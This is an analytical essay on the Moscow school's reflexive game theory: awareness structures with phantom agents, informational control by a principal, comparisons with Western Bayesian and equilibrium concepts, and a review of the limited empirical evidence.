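For example, suppose that in the two-firm market described earlier, firm 2 knows whether θ is 8 or 12 and firm 1 does not. There are two worlds, one for each value of θ. Firm 1 has a single version, which belongs to both worlds. Firm 2 has two versions, one that knows θ is 8 and one that knows θ is 12. If θ is 12, the version that knows θ is 8 is a phantom.

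Chkhartishvili's 2013 lecture sets two conditions for such structures. First, an agent must be present in every world it considers possible. Second, a chain must connect the real world to every other world. Someone in the real world considers one world possible, someone in that world considers another possible, and so on. *Generalized multiple information structure* (Fedyanin and Chkhartishvili, 2024) illustrates the second condition with two people and the weather. If both know that it isn't raining, neither has to think about rain. If one of them is indoors and doesn't know, the other has to consider the rainy world too, because the person indoors may bring an umbrella.

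In equilibrium, each version chooses the action with the best worst case. In symbols, version a_i of agent i chooses an x_i that maximizes

min f_i(θ(ω), x_i, x_−i(ω)),

where the minimum is over all the worlds ω that a_i considers possible, and x_−i(ω) stands for the actions of the other agents' versions in that world. If every version considers only one world possible, this is the ordinary informational equilibrium.

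The worse case for firm 1 is always θ = 8, so it makes 2 units, as if it were certain of low demand. If θ is really 12, firm 2 makes (12 − 2)/3, or 3.33 units. The rule is very cautious, because a single bad possibility can determine the action however unlikely it is. If firm 1 thought the two values equally likely and maximized its average profit, it would make 2.5 units.

After the game, agents rule out worlds that don't fit what they observed. In the real world θ is 12, so firm 1 sees a price of 6.67. If θ were 8, it would see a price of 4. Formally, firm 1 splits into two versions, one for each price. The version that saw 4 is no longer connected to the real world, so it drops out along with the world in which θ is 8. In the next round both firms know that θ is 12 and make 3 units each. Firm 2's profit falls from 16.67 to 13.5, so firm 2 would have preferred firm 1 not to see the price.

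### The three wise men

An announcement can also remove worlds. The lecture works through an old puzzle in which three wise men each wear a white or a black hat, and each sees the other two hats but not his own. All three hats are white. Someone publicly announces that at least one hat is white, then repeatedly asks whether anyone knows the colour of his own hat.

Each of the three men wears a white (W) or black (B) hat, so there are eight possible worlds. Each man has four versions, one for each pair of hats he might see. Only one version of each man is real, so there are three real agents and nine phantoms.

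| Stage | Worlds that remain |
|---|---|
| Before the announcement | WWW, WWB, WBW, BWW, WBB, BWB, BBW, BBB |
| After the announcement | WWW, WWB, WBW, BWW, WBB, BWB, BBW |
| After nobody answers the first time | WWW, WWB, WBW, BWW |
| After nobody answers the second time | WWW |

The announcement rules out BBB. If two hats were black, the man in the white hat would see both and know that his own was white. Nobody answers, which rules out the three worlds with two black hats. If exactly one hat were black, each of the other two men would now know that his own was white, because a second black hat is no longer possible. Nobody answers this time either, so only WWW is left, and at the third question all three men know that their hats are white.

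As in the puzzle about Alice and Bob, the announcement matters even though everyone already knew it was true. The first man thinks his own hat may be black. If it were, the second man would see one black hat and might think his own was black too. He would then imagine a third man who sees two black hats and might think that all three are black. A chain of three steps therefore connects BBB to the real world, and the public announcement removes BBB. If someone had whispered the same words to each man separately, without the others knowing, nobody would have learned anything.

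The lecture's other puzzle involves a long chain of such reasoning. A host thinks of two numbers from 1 to 9, tells one player their sum and the other their product, and asks for the numbers. A player gains 1 for a correct answer and loses 1 for a wrong one, and if both stay silent they get nothing, so under the worst-case rule a player answers only when certain. Both players say they don't know the first seven times they are asked, and the eighth time one of them names the numbers.

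The first round of replies leaves the 18 of the 45 possible pairs whose product can arise in two ways. The second rules out (2, 2), (4, 9) and (6, 6), because each now has a sum that no other remaining pair has. After that, each round removes one pair, in the order (1, 4), (2, 3), (1, 6), (3, 4), (2, 6). That leaves (4, 4) as the only pair that adds up to 8, so the player who knows the sum can answer. In both puzzles the players have to trust one another's reasoning completely, since one player who overlooked a step would mislead everyone else.

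### The child and the bus

A multiple structure still has a fixed list of agents. Fedyanin and Chkhartishvili drop this assumption in their generalized multiple structures, where each world has its own set of agents. An imagined world may contain more or fewer agents than the real one. One version is for agents who prepare for the worst case, and another is for agents who assign probabilities to worlds and maximize their expected payoff.

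Their example is a junction in thick fog. A bus driver wants to turn right and a child wants to cross the road. Neither can see the other, and neither knows whether anyone else is there.

| World | Does the driver consider it possible? | Does the child consider it possible? | After the driver sounds the horn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the bus | Yes | No | Unchanged |
| Only the child | No | Yes | Removed |
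| Both (the real world) | Yes | Yes | The only world left for the child |

The child learns from the horn that there is a bus. The driver still doesn't know whether there is a child, and the child knows this.

Fedyanin and Chkhartishvili include no payoffs and remark that the exact probabilities don't matter much here. That is true of what the driver and the child know, but their actions can depend on the probabilities. Suppose that each gains 1 by going and loses 100 if both go, and that each puts the chance of the other's presence at 0.5%. Going is then worth at least 0.995 − 0.5 = 0.495 on average, so both go and collide. After the horn sounds, the child knows about the bus and waits, which prevents the accident even though the driver has learned nothing and still goes.

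If they prepared for the worst case instead, they would not collide even without the horn, because in equilibrium one of them would wait. But there are two such equilibria, and the model does not determine which agent waits.

Naumov and Pavlova (2025), in *An Epistemic Perspective on Agent Awareness*, also treat awareness of other agents as a form of knowledge. They distinguish between its *de re* and *de dicto* forms. In philosophy, *de re* knowledge usually means knowing of a particular individual, while *de dicto* knowledge means knowing only that someone fits a description. In these terms, the child has *de dicto* knowledge of the driver, and would have *de re* knowledge after recognizing who was at the wheel. They give a complete set of logical rules for reasoning about both forms.

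### Certain that nobody is there

At the junction, each party thinks that any world in which it is present could be the real one. Fedyanin and Chkhartishvili call such a structure regular. An agent in a regular structure may lack information but has no false beliefs, because the real world is always among those it considers possible.

Now suppose the driver is certain that the road is empty. The driver considers only the world with just the bus possible, but is actually in the world with both the bus and the children. The model represents a false belief, in this case that a real participant does not exist, by placing the agent in a world the agent considers impossible. Novikov points out that this differs from unawareness, since an unaware driver would never have thought of children.

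Such a mistake is harder to correct than a doubt. Suppose that everyone knows θ is 8 in the market described earlier, and that firm 1 is certain it has no competitor. It makes 8/3 (about 2.67) units and expects a price of 5.33. Firm 2 exists, knows what firm 1 believes, and makes 1.78 units, so the price is 3.56. This price rules out the only world firm 1 considered possible, which leaves it with none. Removing worlds cannot bring back one the agent had already ruled out, so the theory needs separate rules for this case.

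### Controlling beliefs about who takes part

Novikov's classification of control separates staff control, which changes who takes part, from informational control. With generalized structures, a principal can influence what agents believe about the list of participants without changing the list. Novikov mentions that the principal can invent a participant, conceal one, or reveal one, as the horn does. An auction organizer who places bids under a false name is inventing a participant.

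The effect depends on how agents deal with doubt. Suppose firm 1 is actually alone in the market, θ is still 8, and any competitor firm 1 imagines would know θ and understand firm 1's beliefs.

| What firm 1 believes about a competitor | Output | Price it expects | Price it sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is none | 2.67 | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| There is one with probability 1/2, and it maximizes average profit | 2.35 | 3.76 or 5.65 | 5.65 |
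| There may be one, and it prepares for the worst | 2 | 4 or 6 | 6 |
| There certainly is one | 2 | 4 | 6 |

A cautious firm therefore makes less if it can't rule out a competitor, so a principal who wants this doesn't have to convince it that one exists. The principal also gains nothing by keeping quiet about a real competitor if the firm already prepares for one. But once the firm sees the price of 6, it rules out the competitor and goes back to making 2.67 units.

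The published rules for removing worlds cover only true messages, which never exclude the real world. In a regular structure, true messages can reveal a participant or leave a doubt in place, but the principal would have to lie to make a firm certain of a competitor that doesn't exist. Fedyanin and Chkhartishvili also consider only public messages and leave private ones to future work, although a principal who wants to mislead one agent would usually need private messages.

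### How hard is it to find the best message?

Fedyanin (2025), in the dissertation *Модели информационных процессов в рефлексивном управлении активными сетевыми структурами* ("Models of Information Processes in the Reflexive Control of Active Network Structures"), proves that regular structures are equivalent to Kripke models, a standard kind of model in the logic of knowledge. A Kripke model consists of worlds, with links between those that an agent can't tell apart. Fedyanin converts an awareness structure into a Kripke model by removing the agents and linking the worlds they connected. The resulting models satisfy a set of rules called S5, under which whatever an agent knows is true, and agents know what they know and what they don't.

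Logicians' existing methods therefore apply to the examples of the wise men and of the child and the bus. They don't apply in the same way to most of the deceptions described earlier, because a false belief makes the structure irregular. Novikov conjectures that irregular structures in which each agent considers at least one world possible correspond to KD45, a weaker set of rules that allows beliefs to be false.

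Fedyanin also turns the wise men puzzle into a control problem. There are m yes-or-no facts. The principal decides which agents see which facts, within a limit on the total number of observations, and sends a public message that excludes a given number of worlds. In each round, the agents say whether they know all the facts, without revealing them. The principal wants all the agents to know all the facts as soon as possible.

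The simplest method is to try every option. Fedyanin's bound on the work this takes is doubly exponential in m, the number of facts, so the exponent itself grows exponentially. The number of possible messages alone grows this fast. With m facts there are 2^m worlds, and a true message may exclude any set of the false ones. Three facts therefore allow 128 true messages, five allow over two billion, and for ten the count has 308 digits. The number of agents causes a similar problem. With a million agents, Fedyanin puts the number of worlds at 10^12 for the second level of beliefs and 10^18 for the third.

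In practice, a principal can't search through all the options unless there are very few facts. But the bound applies only to exhaustive search, so it doesn't rule out faster methods for particular problems. Fedyanin finds the best controls for some versions of the puzzle by proof, without searching.

One of these results is that a principal may do worse when it has to exclude more worlds. Suppose there are two switches, both on. Anna sees only the first switch, and Boris sees neither. The principal announces that the switches are not in the position "first on, second off", which excludes one world. Anna can now tell that both are on, and she says that she knows both positions. Boris realizes that she couldn't have known them if the first switch were off, so he also knows that both are on.

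If the principal has to exclude exactly two worlds, no true message works. If it announces that the switches are in the same position, Anna again knows everything, but she would also have known everything if both were off, so Boris learns nothing from her answer. The same happens if it announces that the second switch is on. If it announces that the first switch is on, Anna learns nothing new. A principal therefore can't assume that a more informative message will leave everyone better informed.

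Another way to avoid the search is to assume that people reason more simply. In a model that Fedyanin calls cognitive inertia, agents assume that nothing has changed unless they saw it change, and that nobody else has noticed a change unless they saw that person notice it. Suppose Anna and Boris are both present when a meeting is set for Monday. Later Anna alone hears that it has moved to Tuesday, and later still Boris alone hears that it has moved to Wednesday. Each then thinks the other still expects it on Monday. To work out what one agent thinks another thinks, at any depth, it is enough to find the last time all the agents in the chain observed the fact together. This takes very little computation, but the model assumes that everyone who observes a fact at the same moment also sees who else is observing it.

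## What does the theory add to Western game theory?

Fedyanin showed that regular awareness structures are equivalent to models logicians already had. Economists had tools for describing beliefs about beliefs decades before the Moscow school published its first monograph on reflexive games in 2003.

### Types and priors

In the late 1960s, John Harsanyi found a way to avoid writing out the whole tree of beliefs. He gave each player a type, which stands for everything that determines the player's behaviour, including beliefs about the other players' types. In a Bayesian equilibrium, every type of every player chooses the action with the highest expected payoff.

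For example, suppose that in the two-firm market firm 2 knows whether θ is 8 or 12, while firm 1 thinks both values are equally likely. Firm 2 then has two types. In equilibrium firm 1 makes 2.5 units, and firm 2 makes 1.83 if θ is 8 and 3.17 if θ is 12.

Harsanyi's standard model also assumes a common prior. All players start from the same probability distribution over states and types, so their beliefs differ only because they have received different information. Robert Aumann proved that if such players' probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. The common prior therefore rules out the earlier market example, in which two optimists and a pessimist hold different views of θ and everyone knows it.

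Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir (1985) built a far more general model, the universal type space. A type in this space is a probability distribution over the state and the other players' types, and the space represents every coherent hierarchy of such beliefs. *Reflexion in mathematical models of decision-making* describes the construction as too cumbersome for solving specific problems. Novikov and Chkhartishvili place their own work between the two extremes. They study how outcomes depend on finite hierarchies of beliefs, compatible or not.

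### An awareness structure as a Bayesian game

Bayesian game theory covers this middle ground, at least for the basic structures in which every belief is a single value. In an earlier example, firm 1 believes that θ is 8 but thinks firm 2 takes it to be common knowledge that θ is 12. Suppose that firm 2 also believes that θ is 8 and understands firm 1's mistake. Making each real or phantom agent a type turns this into a Bayesian game.

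| Type | Who this is | Certain that θ is | Certain that it faces | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | The real firm 1 | 8 | 2b | 1.67 |
| 1b | Firm 1 as phantom 2b imagines it | 12 | 2b | 3 |
| 2a | The real firm 2 | 8 | 1a | 2.11 |
| 2b | Firm 2 as the real firm 1 imagines it | 12 | 1b | 3 |

Each type puts all its probability on one case, so its expected payoff is its payoff in that case. The condition for a Bayesian equilibrium is then the same as the condition for an informational equilibrium.

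Any common prior for these types must give the real firm 1, type 1a, a probability of zero. Type 1a is certain that it faces 2b, so if 1a had a positive probability, the two would sometimes meet. Type 2b would then have to give 1a some probability, but it is certain that it faces 1b.

The same reasoning applies to any structure in which all beliefs are single values. If a common prior gives the actual situation a positive probability, every agent must consider that situation possible. An agent that considers only one situation possible must then be certain of the actual one. The true θ is therefore common knowledge, and informational equilibrium is the same as Nash equilibrium. These models are distinctive only because they drop the common prior.

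Novikov accepts that such games remain within the Bayesian framework, and credits Chkhartishvili's 2003 article with establishing the link. He thinks the school has identified a class of Bayesian games that are easy to solve, which is a narrower claim than having a new solution concept. Informational equilibrium extends Nash equilibrium, but Bayesian equilibrium had already done so.

The phantom agents also have a precedent in hypergames, which operations researchers have studied since the 1970s. In a hypergame, each player sees its own version of the game and may be mistaken about the version another player sees. Novikov observes that the standard equilibrium of a simple hypergame is an informational equilibrium in which every agent takes its own θ to be common knowledge. Hypergames are more general in that a player can be wrong about the available actions or about who is playing, while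 awareness structures are more general in that they allow loops of beliefs that never end in common knowledge of a single game.

The school's later structures, which allow mistakes about who is playing, also resemble Western models. One is the prebayesian game, in which each player knows only that it is taking part, assigns no probabilities, and prepares for the worst possible set of other participants. This describes the bus driver and the child in the fog if both prepare for the worst, but not a driver who is certain that the road is empty.

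According to Novikov, each element of the generalized structures appears in some Western model, but no single model combines false beliefs about who is taking part, phantoms that choose actions, and rules for revising beliefs. In the Western models he surveys, the organizer usually decides only whether to disclose the number of participants. In an auction, for example, disclosing the number doesn't change expected revenue if the bidders are risk-neutral and value the item independently, but it does if they are risk-averse. The school's framework also lets a principal decide what to tell each participant.

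### False beliefs that survive

Western theorists also studied false beliefs that observation never corrects. In a self-confirming equilibrium, which Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced in 1993, each player does what is best given its beliefs about the others' strategies, and nothing it observes contradicts those beliefs. For example, an employee who expects to be fired for asking for a raise never asks, and so never learns that the boss would have agreed.

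Conjectural equilibrium specifies what each player observes, much as the school's observation function does. It covers the earlier example in which agents misjudged each colleague's action but saw only the total, which matched their expectations.

The school's definition of stability is stricter because phantom agents must not be surprised either. In another earlier example, both real agents received the payoff of 2 they expected, but agent 1 thought that agent 2 had received 0 and would change its action. That outcome is a conjectural equilibrium, but it is not stable under the school's definition. A stricter Western concept, rationalizable conjectural equilibrium, also rules it out. This concept requires each player's beliefs to be consistent with the others also responding sensibly to what they see. Agent 1's belief does not meet this requirement, because an agent 2 that had received 0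 would not repeat its action.

Berk–Nash equilibrium, which Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced in 2016, is for players who may not include the truth among the explanations they consider. Each player adopts the explanation that best fits what it sees, even if the fit is poor. Suppose a firm is the only seller in a market where the price averages 12 − 2x when it makes x units, with random fluctuations. The firm wrongly thinks that the average is a − x, where a is 8 or 12. Its costs are x²/2, so it thinks its best output is a/3.

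If the firm believes that a is 8, it makes 2.67 units and expects an average price of 5.33. The actual average is 6.67, which is closer to 5.33 than to the 9.33 it would be if a were 12, so the firm goes on believing that a is 8. This is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but it would fail the school's test because the firm doesn't see the price it expected.

| Concept | What the beliefs are about | Must they fit what players see? | Where they come from |
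|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming and conjectural equilibrium | The others' strategies | Yes | Any belief that observation doesn't refute |
| Berk–Nash equilibrium | How actions lead to results | As well as the player's explanations allow | The best-fitting explanation |
| Informational equilibrium | The state, and what others believe about it | No | Given in advance, or chosen by the principal |
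| Stable informational equilibrium | The same | Yes, for phantoms too | The same |

Berk–Nash equilibrium gives a reason for holding one false belief rather than another, whereas the school's definition of stability requires only that the data not contradict the belief. Western research on learning with a wrong model also resembles Novikov's work on teams. In the Western research, overconfident people blame outside causes for poor results and move further and further from their best action. In Novikov's team, member 1 underestimated its colleague's efficiency and then lowered the estimate further.

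The idea of a false belief that survives observation already existed. The school adds a principal who chooses the belief for its effect on the agents and uses stability to check whether it will last. Western economists also model deception, but Novikov points out that the deceiver in their models is a player in the game.

### How can very deep beliefs matter?

The school's finding that two levels of belief are often enough seems to conflict with Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 email game. In a simplified version, two firms can each invest in a joint project that has a 40% chance of being good. If it is good and both invest, each gains 10. A firm that invests alone, or in a bad project, loses 20. A firm that doesn't invest gets nothing.

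Only firm 1 learns whether the project is good. If it is, firm 1's computer automatically emails firm 2's computer. Each computer automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one is lost. Each firm sees how many messages its own computer sent.

If it were common knowledge that the project is good, both firms could invest at equilibrium. With the emails, neither ever does:

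1. If firm 2 receives nothing, the project is almost certainly bad, so firm 2 doesn't invest.
2. If firm 1 knows that the project is good but receives no confirmation, either its own message or the confirmation got lost. The chance that its own message got lost is just over one half, and in that case firm 2 won't invest. Investing would therefore cost firm 1 about 5 on average, even if firm 2 invested in the other case.
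3. If firm 2 receives one message and nothing more, it faces the same odds and doesn't invest either. This reasoning continues without end.

When the project is good, the computers send a hundred messages on average. Each message that arrives adds a level of knowledge about what the other firm knows, but no finite number of levels has the same effect as common knowledge.

Something similar happens in an awareness structure without any probabilities. Suppose firm 1 believes that the project is good, that firm 2 believes this, and so on for fifty levels, but the phantom at the bottom thinks the project is bad. That phantom doesn't invest, so the one above it doesn't either, and this continues up to the real firm. In the two-firm market, by contrast, a mistaken belief lost two thirds of its effect at each level.

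The two results rest on different assumptions and concern different questions. The school's result is about which actions a principal can bring about by choosing agents' beliefs. The investment game has only two actions, and shallow beliefs are enough to produce either. A firm that thinks the project is bad stays out, and one that believes it is common knowledge that the project is good may invest. Deeper levels add no new actions, so the school's result holds here too. But to predict what a firm will do given the beliefs it already holds, a principal may need to know those beliefs at every level.

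### Commitment and the discipline of beliefs

Novikov compares theories of influence by how far the principal must keep to a rule it has announced and by how strictly the agents' beliefs must follow from correct assumptions and evidence. A simplified version of his comparison is a two-by-two table.

| | Beliefs follow from a correct prior | Beliefs may be false or inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| The principal is bound by its rule | Bayesian persuasion | Persuading people who have different priors or don't update by Bayes' rule |
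| The principal is not bound | Cheap talk, concordant control | Reflexive control, deception |

The earlier example of a seller and a buyer shows how much the second axis matters. Half of the products are good, and the buyer adopts one only if it thinks the chance of its being good is at least 3/4. If the buyer adopts a share q of all products and its beliefs are right on average, at least 3q/4 of all products must be both adopted and good. Since only half are good, q can't exceed 2/3, whatever test the seller uses. If the buyer instead accepts the seller's word, the seller can call every product good and raise q to 1. The buyer then loses an average of 1 per product, so the scheme lasts only if the buyer never discovers the products' quality.

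The principal's greater power in reflexive control therefore comes from assuming that the agents have weaker defences. In Bayesian persuasion, the prior limits what a message can make the buyer believe, whereas in the school's models the principal is limited by which beliefs it can create and, if it wants them to last, by what the agents observe.

Novikov places the models with several possible worlds closer to Western work on verifiable disclosure, because messages in these models are true and only rule worlds out. Another kind of influence he names, telling an agent what the principal has told the others, has no exact Western counterpart. In Western information design, everyone knows which messages the principal might send to whom, so the principal couldn't give each of two agents a false account of what the other has heard.

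Novikov scores his own school above the Western one on informational control, but this overstates the difference between them. One reason he gives is that information design covers only full commitment and consistent beliefs. Yet the same survey describes Western models with partial commitment, different priors and non-Bayesian updating, and concludes that Western research since 2015 has been moving toward the settings his school studies.

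### Two literatures that rarely meet

The Moscow school has compared its work with Western mechanism design since the 1990s, although its 2003 monograph did not yet discuss Mertens and Zamir's universal space. Western economists have paid the school almost no attention. Novikov found no references to the English editions of its books in the core literature on mechanism design, including *Econometrica* and the *American Economic Review*. The citations he found come from Russian authors and from engineering.

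Language can't fully explain this, since English-language books by the school appeared between 2013 and 2021. Novikov attributes it to the separation between economists and control theorists, and notes that Western authors do cite Russian results when they are published in journals and use terms familiar to those authors.

The separation also leads to duplicated work. In the Western level-k models, which appeared in the mid-1990s, a player of level k assumes that everyone else is at level k − 1. M. I. Geraskin, who applies the school's methods to competing firms, uses the same rule to define ranks of reflexion but doesn't compare his models with the Western ones. But the school's own model of strategic reflexion includes level-k reasoning as a special case.

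### Lepskiy's objections

Vladimir Lepskiy, a psychologist at the Institute of Philosophy in Moscow and a student of Lefebvre, criticizes game theory on different grounds. In *Рефлексивность в управлении социальными системами* ("Reflexivity in the Control of Social Systems", 2021), he objects to the principle of the guaranteed result, under which a decision-maker prepares for the worst case. He argues that it ignores how the other side thinks and avoids an intellectual contest with it. He is criticizing the game theory of the 1950s and 1960s, and he credits Novikov and Chkhartishvili with generalizing several equilibrium concepts.

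The school often uses the same principle, but the objection mostly doesn't apply to its work. In the example of the two workers with a shared target, the principal first works out how each worker will reason, and is cautious only about which equilibrium will result. The worst-case rule for agents with several possible worlds also takes the other side's thinking into account, since a firm that follows it considers how its competitor thinks in each world.

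In *Методологический и философский анализ развития проблематики управления* ("A Methodological and Philosophical Analysis of the Development of Control Studies"), Lepskiy (2019) groups informational equilibrium with approaches that treat control as a relation between two thinking subjects. He reports that such approaches face sharp criticism for being fragmented and neglecting the influence of culture. Novikov and Chkhartishvili had already written in 2014 that the humanities' work on reflexion had not produced constructive formal results. This defends their method but doesn't show that culture is unimportant. Culture may well affect whether a manufacturer trusts a middleman's report, whereas the school's model simply assumes that the manufacturer trusts it.

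Lepskiy also describes techniques that the school's models do not cover. One is to stop people from reflecting at all, which he illustrates with cults. Another is to hide who is making the decisions. In his experiments, a player who had beaten every other participant one on one lost to pairs of weaker players. He attributes this to the difficulty of modelling an opponent without knowing which of the two is deciding.

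In double reflexive control, one side discovers that the other is trying to steer it, pretends that the attempt has worked, and exploits the other's false confidence. The school's basic model can't represent this when the principal is the one being deceived, because it leaves the principal out of the awareness structure and so gives it no beliefs for an agent to manipulate.

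## Has the theory been tested on people or data?

Lepskiy's objections concern situations that the school's models leave out. There is also little evidence on whether people behave as the models predict in the situations they do cover. Novikov himself lists weak empirical validation among his school's shortcomings. He gives two examples of such validation from his own tradition: a business game that compared rules for dividing a resource, and an analysis of social network data. Neither tests informational equilibrium or stability.

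The school's practical applications don't fill this gap, because they mostly concern planning and incentives rather than beliefs, and almost nobody outside the school has assessed them. One of the few with a figure for its results is the introduction of project offices in government departments in 2022, after which the share of late milestones fell from over 20% to about 13%.

The remaining evidence consists of a model fitted to a known result, estimates from market and network data, and experiments by Western economists on how far ahead people think.

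### The beef buyers

The experiment on the beef importer's customers comes closest to testing reflexive control, because one group heard about what other buyers knew. Customers who heard that a shortage was coming ordered twice as much as normal, and those who also heard that few people knew about it ordered six times as much as normal.

Chkhartishvili's lecture takes these figures from Robert Cialdini's popular book on the psychology of influence. They originate in a 1982 study by A. Knishinsky, cited in Cardinal Path's marketing article *persuasive web design part 6 scarcity*. Neither the lecture nor the article gives the number of customers or how much their orders varied, so the figures of two and six may be less precise than they look.

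The lecture models the customers as n firms that sell beef in the same market. The retail price is Q minus total sales, and the wholesale price is c. At equilibrium, each firm sells (Q − c)/(n + 1) units per period. According to the lecture, firms order twice this amount if they think everyone knows that supplies will stop, and six times this amount if they think that only a fifth of the firms know.

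The lecture doesn't show the steps, but both figures follow if the firms stock up for exactly one extra period. Suppose there are 99 firms and Q − c is 100, so each firm normally sells 1 unit per period. If they all know that supplies will stop, each orders 1 unit for now and 1 for the next period. If only 19 know, only those 19 will have stock to sell in the next period. Each can then sell 100/20 = 5 units, so it orders 6 in total.

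With many firms, the order is 1 + 1/s times the normal amount, where s is the share of firms thought to know.

| Share thought to know | All | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order, as a multiple of normal | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 11 |

The lecture offers no evidence that the buyers had a fifth in mind, which is simply the share that produces the observed figure. The factor of two also depends on a choice, since firms that expected the shortage to last two periods would order three times the normal amount. The customers also heard that supplies would fall, while in the model they stop. If each of the 99 firms could still buy half its normal amount in the second period, the two groups would order 1.5 and 3.5 times the normal amount. The model has enough free choices to match both figures, so the match shows only that reasoning about competitors could have produced these orders.

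A simpler possible explanation is that the third group just took the warning more seriously. Brock and Fromkin's "commodity theory", as described in media-studies.ca's summary of Cialdini's chapter on scarcity, holds that people value information more when it seems exclusive. In Cardinal Path's version, that group heard that the information came from an exclusive source, which is not quite the same as hearing that few competitors knew.

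An experimenter could separate the two explanations by repeating the study with buyers who don't compete, such as school canteens in different towns. If the lecture's model is right, exclusivity should make no difference to them, whereas commodity theory implies they would still order more. The experimenter could also tell competing buyers how many others know. Raising the share from a fifth to two fifths should cut their orders from 6 times the normal amount to 3.5 times.

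### Reasoning ranks from market shares

M. I. Geraskin's papers on competition between a few large firms use market shares to estimate how deeply the firms reason. A firm of rank 0 takes its rivals' outputs as fixed, and a firm of any higher rank works out how rivals one rank below it would respond to its output. With two firms, linear demand and linear costs, a firm of rank r expects its rival to cut output by r/(r + 1) of a unit for every extra unit the firm makes. Firms of higher rank produce more because they expect their rivals to cut output more in response.

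If the two firms have the same unit costs, their outputs are proportional to r + 1, where r is a firm's rank. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 30. A firm of rank 1 then makes 35 units and its rival of rank 0 makes 17.5, so a market share of two thirds suggests that the firms differ in rank.

Other assumptions give the same market shares. Firms of ranks 3 and 1 would also split the market two to one, although they would make 60 units in total instead of 52.5. If both firms had rank 0 but the larger one had unit costs of 12.5, their outputs and the price would be the same as in the first case. An analyst who overestimates the larger firm's costs will therefore attribute its output to deep reasoning when the firm is just more efficient.

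Novikov's account of these papers gives no sample size or measure of fit. Even accurate estimates would provide little evidence about informational control, because Geraskin's firms all know one another's profit functions and are unsure only about how their rivals will react. The ranks measure strategic reflexion, which the theory of informational control treats as fixed.

### Opinions about masks on a social network

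The school's most detailed work with data is on social networks. In *Models of Joint Dynamics of Opinions and Actions in Online Social Networks* (2023), Gubanov and Novikov studied attitudes to medical masks on the Russian network VKontakte from March 2020 to February 2021. Their data include tens of thousands of posts, with millions of comments and likes.

A program classified each comment as for masks, against them or neutral. Gubanov and Novikov count a user's comments as opinions and likes as actions, and they score each like by the classification of the comment liked. An "action" in favour of masks is therefore a like on a comment that favours them, whether or not the user wore a mask.

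They first predicted each week's opinions and likes across the whole network from the previous week's. The share of comments in favour of masks depended almost entirely on its own previous value. In their preferred model for comments against masks, the previous share of such comments had a weight of 75%, likes against masks 15%, and comments in favour 10%.

They then fitted models to individual active users. Their breakdown by sex covers 162 users for opinions and 62 for likes. They measured error on a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 is a perfect fit.

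| | Average error, same trust rule for all users | Average error, best trust rule for each user | Improvement of the latter over assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | 20 | 14 | 77% |
| Likes | 26 | 17 | 74% |

A trust rule determines how much weight a user gives to a friend's comment or like. For 36% of users, the rule that best predicted their opinions gave more weight to information that differed more from their own view. For 25% the opposite rule worked best, and for 30% the choice of rule made no difference. Of the variables, friends' opinions improved the predictions least.

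The fit improves partly because the model is more flexible. Each user's model has seven coefficients and its own trust rule, so it will match past data more closely than a simple rule would, even if it forecasts no better.

The models of the whole network are the part of these data most relevant to informational control. Adding a constant, a time trend and the number of original posts reduced the error by 18–31% for opinions and 2–8% for likes. Gubanov and Novikov suggest that the number of posts may reflect deliberate outside influence. But no experimenter varied the posts, and news about the pandemic could have affected both posts and opinions. In the third part of the study, Gubanov and Novikov fitted threshold models, in which a user switches sides once enough pressure builds up, and compared them with the linear ones.

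Users in the linear models adjust their views toward what they read. They have no beliefs about other people's beliefs and do not choose best responses, so even an excellent fit to data would be evidence for the school's models of social influence rather than its reflexive games.

### How many steps ahead do people think?

Western economists have run many experiments on depth of reasoning. In one well-known game, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50 and names 33. A player who expects the others to name 33 names 22. According to Novikov, people choose 33 and 22 most often.

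The result is awkward for the theory of informational control. Because the rules of the game are common knowledge, informational equilibrium coincides with Nash equilibrium, in which everyone names 0. *Reflexion in mathematical models of decision-making* accepts that Nash equilibrium often fails to describe one-round experiments, partly because people find the equilibrium hard to compute and doubt that their opponents will compute it. The same difficulty affects most of the school's awareness structures, since they end in phantom agents who share a view of the game and play its equilibrium.

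The cognitive hierarchy model describes such experiments by assuming that people differ in how many steps they reason, and that each person expects everyone else to reason fewer steps. The number of steps follows a Poisson distribution with a mean close to 1.5 in most games. With a mean of exactly 1.5, 22% of people don't reason about the others, 33% reason one step, 25% two steps, and 19% three or more.

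These figures suggest how much a principal can gain by influencing deeper beliefs. In the two-firm market, each firm makes 2 units if it is common knowledge that θ is 8. If the principal changes just one of firm 1's beliefs from 8 to 12, the effect depends on how many steps firm 1's manager reasons. A manager who reasons one step uses only their own estimate of θ, one who reasons two steps also considers what the competitor believes, and so on.

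| Belief that the principal changes | Change in output if the manager reasons that far | Share of people who do | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's own estimate | +1.33 | 78% | +1.04 |
| What it thinks firm 2 believes | −0.44 | 44% | −0.20 |
| What it thinks firm 2 thinks firm 1 believes | +0.15 | 19% | +0.03 |
| One level deeper | −0.05 | 7% | −0.003 |

The true effects of the deeper beliefs would be even smaller. In the cognitive hierarchy model, a manager who reasons three steps thinks only 31% of other people reason two steps, and so gives little weight to what those people would do.

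Mistakes about deep beliefs also reduce payoffs only slightly. A manager who ignored the third-order belief in the table would expect to lose about 0.03 out of a profit of nearly 7. *Reflexion in mathematical models of decision-making* notes that models fit experimental data better if they assume people make mistakes more often when those mistakes reduce their payoff less. Informational equilibrium allows no such mistakes, since every real and phantom agent chooses an exact best response.

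Shallow reasoning can make a scheme fail completely. In the earlier example of two workers who must do 5 units together, the principal tells the first that the target is 2 and the second that it is 3. Each is also told that the other thinks the target is 1, and assumes that this disagreement is common knowledge. The scheme works only if each worker expects no help, which takes three steps of reasoning. The first worker must reason that the second knows the first believes the target is 2, and so expects the first to do 2 units. Since the second supposedly thinks 1 unit is enough, the second will do nothing.

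Suppose instead that both workers reason two steps, and that people who don't reason at all do a random amount of work between 0 and 4 units. The first worker expects the second to do 1 unit, to be sure of reaching the supposed target of 1. The first worker therefore does only 1 unit, and by the same reasoning the second does 2. Together they do 3 units instead of 5, and neither gets the bonus.

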